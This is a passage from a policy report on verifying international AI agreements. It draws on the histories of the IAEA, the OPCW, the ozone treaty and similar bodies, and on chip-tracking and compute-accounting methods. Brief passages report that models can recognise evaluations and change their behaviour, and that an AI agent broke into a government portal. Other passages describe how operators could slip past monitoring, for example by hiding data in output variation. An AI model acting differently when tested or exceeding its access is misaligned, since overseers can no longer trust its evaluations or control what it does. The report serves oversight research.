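**North Korea** shows the opposite failure. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them see two waste sites that might have settled the matter, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003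 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, more than 13 years after the Board's first report.

The inspectors had done their job, but other governments had no response they were willing to use, because a war could have destroyed Seoul, and China did not want North Korea to collapse. North Korea also used the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a state to build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

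**Iran** combines both problems. In 2002 an exile group exposed a secret Iranian enrichment site that inspectors had not found. The inspectors then documented Iran's violations in detail, and the resulting sanctions brought Iran to negotiate. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) takes this as evidence that agreements depend on the politics of their most powerful members, because the IAEA can verify compliance but cannot enforce it.

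Iran then exceeded the limits and, from February 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and both attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is more than ten significant quantities.

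Nobody outside Iran now knows for certain where that uranium is. The agency had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. It has never seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in Iran in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The check on the highly enriched uranium is more than a year overdue against the goal of one month.

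Iran says the attacks have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replies that the attacks don't suspend Iran's obligations. The great powers disagree about what to do, as they did over North Korea. In November 2025 the United States urged the Board to act, while the Russian government's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025) said that nothing in the agency's report called for a resolution.

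The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, but they also left inspectors not knowing what Iran has. Scher and colleagues' treaty and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence strategy both keep force in reserve against a dangerous AI project. Iran's case suggests that using force may leave everyone less certain about what survives.

South Africa is the agency's greatest success. The country built six nuclear bombs outside the NPT, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. To check that it had declared everything, inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to work out how much uranium the plant should have produced, then compared this with what they could measure. They found no sign that anything was missing.

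Inspection could confirm South Africa's decision to disarm but had not caused it. The government had already made that decision, as the war in Angola and apartheid were both ending. Inspection would also be harder to apply to AI. Logs might show how a company had used its chips, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a finished model.

### How many states the treaty held back

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The NPT explains at most part of the difference, because Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast and many governments had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. The United States protected some of them and put heavy pressure on others, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

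Researchers also cannot simply compare members with non-members, because countries that did not want the bomb were more willing to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The political scientist Richard Betts was more sceptical. He argued that if the treaty had prevented proliferation by itself, someone should be able to name a country it had stopped, and he could think of none.

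The two positions are compatible. A treaty can make the bomb less attractive to many governments without being the deciding reason for any of them, for example by assuring each one that its neighbours are not building it. Rivals in an AI stag hunt would need the same kind of assurance. But no one has a reliable count of the countries the NPT held back, and their restraint may depend on American protection. Di Sario reports that Poland, Japan and South Korea are considering nuclear weapons as they lose confidence in that protection.

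### What AI has in common with uranium

Both technologies depend on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier training needs advanced chips. Backovsky and Bryson point out that American controls on those chips already resemble the controls on nuclear equipment. But chips, unlike uranium, have millions of ordinary uses, so an inspector who finds a thousand of them still has to find out what they are for, whereas finding weapons-grade uranium in an undeclared building is enough to establish a violation.

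Visible facilities make verification easier for both nuclear technology and AI. The largest data centres are easier to find than a small enrichment plant, which can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's did at Fordow. This advantage doesn't extend to smaller clusters or to work on better training methods, which researchers can do in an ordinary office.

The civilian value of nuclear technology made the NPT's bargain possible, because poorer countries accepted inspectors partly in return for help with power stations and cancer treatment. AI is worth more to more countries, which should make access to it a stronger reward. But a government can already download a capable open model without accepting inspections, so the offer would have to be something scarcer, such as chips or the use of frontier models.

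The role of **private developers** is a bigger change. Governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, and the agency has dealt mainly with officials ever since. Findlay calls this a flaw and would bring AI companies in from the start. He suggests the International Labour Organization as an alternative model, since employers and trade unions sit there alongside governments. Companies would bring expertise that officials lack, but they would also help write the rules for their own inspection.

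Material accounting works less well for AI models because they can be copied. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves the store 25 kg short, which the next stocktaking may reveal, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Safeguards for AI would therefore have to concentrate on the period before a model exists, and after that on preventing theft rather than detecting it.

The timing of nuclear inspections doesn't carry over either, because AI can move faster. The one-month detection goal suits a material that takes weeks to turn into a weapon. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run on 1,000 hidden chips would exceed their cap in about 12 days, so a monthly check could come more than two weeks too late. An AI inspectorate would need closer to continuous monitoring.

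### Measuring uranium and measuring capability

The most serious objection to the nuclear comparison is that inspectors have no equivalent of a significant quantity for AI. The physics of uranium is the same in every country and every year, but no physical measurement shows what a model could do. Developers instead test models on sets of tasks, which can miss an ability because nobody thought to look for it or because users later find a better way to draw it out.

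Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal numbers does not solve the problem. Rost argues more broadly that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what is being overseen. Inspectors could evaluate Iraq's calculations and North Korea's plutonium once they had access to them, but they may not be able to evaluate a system that is more capable than they are.

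Inspectors could count chips instead. The number of operations a chip can perform per second is known, so the number of chips and the time available give an upper limit on the size of a training run. Wasil mentions proposals to monitor AI chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Rivals could agree on such a limit without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, if they could check the chips.

But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds a year. If the significant quantity for uranium fell that fast, it would drop from 25 kg to less than 1 kg in three years, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller stores. Chip counts also leave out what developers do after training, such as letting a model run for longer or giving it better tools.

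Compute is also harder to audit afterwards than uranium. An inspector who fails to measure some uranium can measure it later unless somebody has moved it, but a chip's past operations leave no trace except in records, which the owner could falsify. Counting chips is therefore most useful for setting an upper bound on what a developer could have trained, with tests of the finished model as a separate check.

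### The countries that nuclear inspectors leave alone

Even with a perfect measure, AI inspections would differ politically from nuclear ones. The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so it has never required them of the United States or China. An AI agency would have to begin with those two countries, which are furthest ahead, and ask them to accept inspections in their most valuable laboratories.

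Waiting for every important country to join could keep an agreement from ever taking effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 listed countries, which gives each of them a veto. It is still not in force, so nobody can use its on-site inspections. Findlay would rather start with most of the key players than wait for all of them. For frontier AI, though, "most" would have to include both the United States and China, since either could continue the race alone.

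Governments may also need to agree about the danger before they accept intrusive inspections. Wasil points out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before the IAEA existed, while experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it came after Hiroshima, so shared fear was not enough.

The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons are the closer nuclear precedent for Washington and Beijing. Each side counted the other's missiles with its own satellites and, later, its own inspectors. If one side violated a treaty, the other could respond by building more missiles, so neither needed the Security Council to punish violations.

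## What bodies for chemicals, pathogens, the ozone layer and aviation show

The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with their treaties by counting missiles. Chemical weapons are harder to count because many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial goods, such as the chlorine used to disinfect drinking water. AI chips also have ordinary uses, so in this respect they are more like chemicals than like uranium.

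Governments began negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and it took effect in April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has about 500 staff. All but four countries (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) have joined the convention.

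### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't measure intentions, so their routine work relies on lists of chemicals and quantities. An AI treaty could copy this by combining broad red lines with a compute threshold for deciding where to inspect.

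OPCW members declare any chemical weapons they have, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors watch the destruction of weapons continuously, but only spot-check the factories. They planned 200 industrial inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Private companies have accepted these visits for almost thirty years, which is encouraging for proposals to inspect data centres.

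A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, either the United States or China could stop an inspection alone. The host may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and delay access for up to 120 hours. That may be too little time to clean up a chemical plant, but someone could copy an AI model and wipe the logs in an afternoon.

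No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). An accuser would have to share some of its evidence, might be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a retaliatory request. Members have preferred to set up special missions for particular cases. Trapp warns that nobody has agreed in advance on these missions' procedures or standard of proof, so a government that dislikes the findings can attack both.

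### Declared stockpiles and undeclared ones

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of it, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Russia and the United States had both missed the final deadline of 2012, but other members chose to keep monitoring the work rather than punish them. Few arms treaties have achieved as much, although the destruction covered only the stocks that governments had agreed to give up.

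Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared, but Syria kept part of its programme secret, and its forces continued to use sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. Wasil notes that Russia blocked anything stricter in the UN Security Council.

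The OPCW's team for identifying perpetrators, established in 2018, could not enter Syria until February 2025, after President Assad had fallen. Its report on a chlorine attack of October 2016 came out in January 2026. A friendly government was in power by then, but when inspectors went to a base near Aleppo that month to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, they learned that the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 19 of 26 known gaps in Syria's declaration as still open in March. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing "a significant change in circumstances" (L'Orient Today's report), and 66 countries co-sponsored the decision, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate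 Syria's Rights* (2026).

Russia is a harder case because it is a great power. The OPCW has confirmed that three sets of samples Ukraine collected near the front contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. It hasn't said who used the gas. Ukraine had asked only what the chemicals were, and the OPCW's mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. Members have penalized Russia politically by keeping it off the Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, receiving 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

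The OPCW also cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, which has mattered in Sudan. Videos and documents obtained by the *Washington Post* suggest that Sudan's army made and tested chlorine bombs. A former OPCW official told The National (2026) that the material looked like a chemical weapons programme, and that only member states could order an inquiry. Sudan's own committee found no evidence. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions and demanded access for the OPCW. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection, which Sudan would have no right to refuse. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that in late November the Council was still considering the matter and the OPCW's head was offering Sudan technical help with an investigation. African states had by then left Sudan out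 of their latest group of Council members, according to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026).

An AI agency with the same rules could receive videos of a secret data centre and still have to wait for a government's formal request before investigating. Its founders could avoid this by letting the agency's head open an inquiry without one, but the United States and China would have to accept that they might be investigated themselves.

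### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many don't. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector could investigate. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist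 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits and short-notice investigations. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Talks collapsed that year. The two objections are hard to satisfy together, because inspections thorough enough to catch more cheats would also expose more secrets. AI companies and defence ministries could raise the same objections to inspections of AI.

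Even imperfect checks might have made a biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet one riskier to run. In 1995 UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported many tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed, and Iraq then admitted to having had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war, but they found the programme by tracing its supplies, which is also the idea behind tracking AI chips.

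### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

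Several parts of the design reinforced one another:

- **Trade:** Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive as others joined.
- **Money:** Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid the added cost of switching to other chemicals.
- **Substitutes:** A few companies made most CFCs. DuPont, the largest, backed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements.
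- **Review:** Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds everyone, with no new ratification.

Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The original treaty only required members to halve CFC production. In 1990 they agreed to end it in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The negotiators didn't have to get the limits right at first because members could easily change them later.

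Members of the ozone treaty usually help violators before threatening them. When Russia missed its deadline for ending CFC production in the 1990s, other governments paid to close the factories. Cheating can also be detected from outside the country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

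The American controls on chip exports are a version of the Montreal Protocol's trade measure for AI. But they don't let a country regain access by accepting limits, as countries could regain trade by joining the Protocol. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would. AI has no fund comparable to the Protocol's, and WAICO doesn't ask poorer countries to restrict anything in return for its help.

A bigger difficulty is the lack of substitutes. A refrigerator works just as well with a different gas, whereas much of what customers want from a frontier model is the same general ability that makes it dangerous. Specialised systems for drug discovery or weather forecasting could meet some of that demand, but a company that hoped to sell a machine able to do any office job would still lose most of its market.

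The UN's AI Panel provides scientific review, but there are no binding limits that could be tightened in response to its findings. The ozone treaty's pace might also be too slow for AI. Its first two major revisions came about 30 months apart. If the software tasks that AI agents can manage keep doubling in size every four to seven months, they would grow about 20- to 180-fold in that time.

The Montreal Protocol differs from an AI agreement most in its incentives. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. A government in that position can act without trusting others to do the same. In both cases of the two-state example earlier, however, a state that paces alone gets the worst result. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a treaty can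 control an industry and keep up with science, but weak evidence that rivals will restrain themselves in a race.

### Aviation, disease, climate and physics

After a workshop with experts on international governance bodies, Microsoft concluded that which body AI most resembles matters less than which of their functions AI needs. Four other bodies, which deal with chemicals, pathogens, the ozone layer and aviation, each perform a useful function.

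The proposal to certify countries' AI rules resembles the audits of national regulators by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), founded under a 1944 treaty. ICAO can't ground an airline, but governments act on what it finds. In 2015 its auditors reported serious failings in Thailand's oversight. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. The Thai regulator re-examined the country's airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

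This works less well when the weak regulator belongs to the leading manufacturer's country. American officials had left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. If other governments accepted American approval of frontier models, they would depend on American officials in the same way, and those officials now depend heavily on the companies.

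Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Governments strengthened the rules in 2005, after China concealed the SARS epidemic for months. At the end of 2019, the organisation nevertheless learned of the first Covid cases in Wuhan from a public notice online rather than a formal report from China. Governments face no penalty for failing to report, and a country that does report can suffer for it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from the region within days.

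An AI reporting rule would have the same problem. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. A 24-hour deadline would help only if companies expected to be treated worse for hiding an incident than for admitting it, for example because prompt reports led to lower penalties.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments but has no power over anyone's emissions. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for the climate convention they signed two years later. Governments approve each summary line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but lengthens a process that takes five to seven years for a full assessment. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by more than half since 1990, so agreement on the science wasn't enough to curb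 them.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to pool their physics research. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members therefore had little to lose by sharing, and Soviet physicists worked with CERN during the Cold War. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A joint frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its models secret, and its work would have obvious military and commercial value. CERN is a better model for shared safety research than for such a laboratory, because publishing most safety results would help everyone.

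| Body | AI function it could model | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Routine inspection of private industry, and checks on declared systems | It needs a member's request to investigate, and great powers can shield violators |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A broad prohibition that states the norm | Nobody checks, so a large secret programme can survive for years |
| Montreal Protocol | Limits that tighten with the science, backed by trade measures and a fund | It depended on substitutes and on benefits to countries that acted alone |
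| ICAO | Audits of national AI regulators, with market access at stake | Other countries rely on the leading country's regulator, which may be too close to its industry |
| International Health Regulations | Rapid reporting of AI incidents | Governments can delay without penalty and may suffer for reporting |
| IPCC | A shared scientific assessment of risks | It is slow, and governments can accept the findings without acting |
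| CERN | Joint research on AI safety | Open sharing is unlikely to survive military and commercial rivalry |

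## Could an agreement on AI be verified?

An AI inspectorate would need a way to tell whether countries were keeping their promises, whichever of these bodies it was modeled on. To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to find out where a country's AI chips are, what the chips are doing and what the resulting models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem along these lines. Each step is harder than the one before. Governments could start counting chips now, but checking what the chips compute requires equipment that nobody has finished building, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

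### Finding the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. Inspectors could number each AI chip as it left the factory and record every sale and move. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Countries would have to declare their data centres, and inspectors would then visit, count a random sample of the chips and install cameras. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to be willing to let the inspectors in. The system would also have to cover Chinese chip factories, which depend less on foreign suppliers every year.

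A chip could also help prove its location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer instead. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips secure enough to resist a government would take at least two years to develop.

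Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, and electricity records can show its power use. These methods work best on the biggest sites. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret buildings might succeed if a treaty covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rather track the chips themselves. A site with 3,200 chips would need about 4.5 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That is no more than a large factory uses, and the site could be hidden among the world's tens of thousands of ordinary data centres.

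### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the cap takes about 290,000 chip-days. A developer could complete the run in 90 days with about 3,200 chips.

Inspectors could enforce the cap through *compute accounting*. The operator of a data centre would declare every job, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs were real and added up to nearly all the available chip time. The accounts would have to be precise, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret run at the cap would use only 3.2% of capacity for 90 days. Inspectors whose estimate of capacity was off by 5% could miss it.

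Power meters alone are unlikely to be that precise. Software that combines power, network and chip-usage data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the operators in that experiment weren't trying to hide anything. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

Inspectors could get better evidence by repeating parts of the declared work:

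1. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used since the last copy.
2. The operator gives the inspectors a *hash* of each record, a short code computed from the data. The code does not reveal the data, but any later change to the record would produce a different code.
3. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
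4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps and checks that it arrives at the next copy.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, *k* random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 1% of the records false, 300 checks would find a false record about 95% of the time.

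*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system of this kind for companies that train models on a customer's behalf. It repeats the work inside a sealed part of the processor. The saved copies are essential because two honest runs with different random starting points end in different models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. Even from the same starting point, tiny rounding differences can produce different results. The method in *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts any result within a measured range of normal variation. A wider range leads to fewer false accusations but makes it easier for a false record to pass.

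None of this exposes a job that the operator never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's connections to the outside world, since a secret training run is of little use if the finished model cannot leave the building. A device on every cable would compute hashes of everything that passes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later ask to have the data behind any of them compared with the declared jobs in a secure facility. Each side could watch the other's equipment through splitters in the optical fibre, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

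Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the design could still leak data, because a model's answers vary slightly for harmless reasons and an operator could hide information in that variation. They estimate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software that is a step towards doing so. The design also assumes that guards have blocked every other route by which data could leave the building.

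Chips could also record how they are used. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and the owner can tamper with them. A more secure version would put a small guard processor next to each chip, inside a case that disables the chip if somebody opens it. This processor could count operations, or stop the chip when a licence expired. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The links would be fast enough to deliver answers to users but too slow for large-scale training. That may not work for long, because startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger. If no available method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require operators to switch the chips off,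 and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

People are another source of evidence, since a secret training run needs engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, three of which are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The other three are security features in the chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

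### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Suppose the inspectors enforced the cap of 10²⁵ operations perfectly. If better training methods then halved the compute needed for a given capability, 1,600 chips could produce in 90 days what had taken 3,200. A developer could instead keep using all 3,200 and get a more capable model without breaking the rule.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The range makes a big difference to how many chips would match the original 3,200:

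| Time for the compute needed to halve | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 610 | 115 |
| 8 months | 1,100 | 400 |
| 14 months | 1,800 | 980 |

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small-scale experiment covering 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed halved about every 13 months, near the slow end of the range. Most of the improvement came from data, so a treaty that restricted research on training methods would have to restrict work on datasets too.

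Progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. The figures are for models after *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

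This doesn't mean a compute cap now weakens seven times as fast, because OpenAI may have used more compute as well as better methods, and a cap would limit the compute. The timing may also be misleading. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Spreading the 2026 gains over those two years as well gives a fall of roughly 0.06 a year, still more than twice the earlier rate.

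The measurement could be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Broader indices of what models can do show no such break. METR tried to explain this discrepancy in a note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The safest conclusion is that the rate can change abruptly, so a treaty that lowered its cap on a fixed schedule could fall behind within a year.

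Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A violator who could hide only 32 chips would need about 25 years to finish a run that takes 90 days on 3,200 chips. But at the rates in the table, better training methods would offset this slowdown in roughly three to eight years.

### Finding out what a model can do

Inspectors could avoid the problem of a weakening cap if they measured the model itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for OpenAI and its competitors. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, even though they had about the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training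 that rewards a model for good answers.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), warns that a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into that later stage. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed.

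The measure is also open to cheating. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Inspectors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to read the training code and data. Larsen and his colleagues still support a limit as a first standard that others could improve.

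Testing a model on dangerous tasks is more direct, but if the model fails them, that proves little, because testers can miss an ability and models can recognise a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 36 tests of what models can do and 19 tests of whether they behave well. Recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind of test they were taking, often because the setting looked fake.

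Testers have so far dealt with some of these doubts by asking the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made the evaluators more confident that the results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). That is reasonable when the company cooperates with the evaluator, but a Chinese inspector could hardly accept an American company's word. The inspector would also need proof that the tested model was the one the company actually used.

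### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published research, and governments or chipmakers may have made more progress in secret. The table shows the methods that matter most for a treaty.

| Ansari's rating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Visits to data centres, cloud companies' usage records, rough power monitoring, customs data on chip shipments |
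| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by signal timing, identity checks on cloud customers, software that recognises training even when the operator disguises it |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, training records that inspectors can re-run, guard processors, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Chips with built-in limits on their connections, training runs that start only after several governments approve them |

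Ansari cites an estimate that the methods built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop. New chips would then need about four more years to replace enough of the old ones. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the methods would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects that chipmaking could spread to more countries from about 2032, and governments would then find it harder to make every manufacturer include the methods.

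Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because some equipment could be added to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one kind of guard processor in less than two years and then attach it to chips already in data centres. The network device in Cankaya and colleagues' design would not require new AI chips either.

Ansari puts visits to data centres at the core of treaty verification, and these are ready now. Ansari also concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature, but that is true only of the automatic ones. Governments that wanted an agreement soon could therefore have one if they accepted many more human inspectors, who would see much more than a sealed device would record.

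### Inspection and secrets

An inspector who can read a laboratory's training code can tell whether the laboratory is keeping the rules, but can also learn how to build a better model and could take that knowledge home to a rival country. Inspection could then speed up the race it was meant to slow. Some data centres also run military or intelligence work, which governments would be even less willing to show. Companies would similarly fear that inspectors might later work for competitors.

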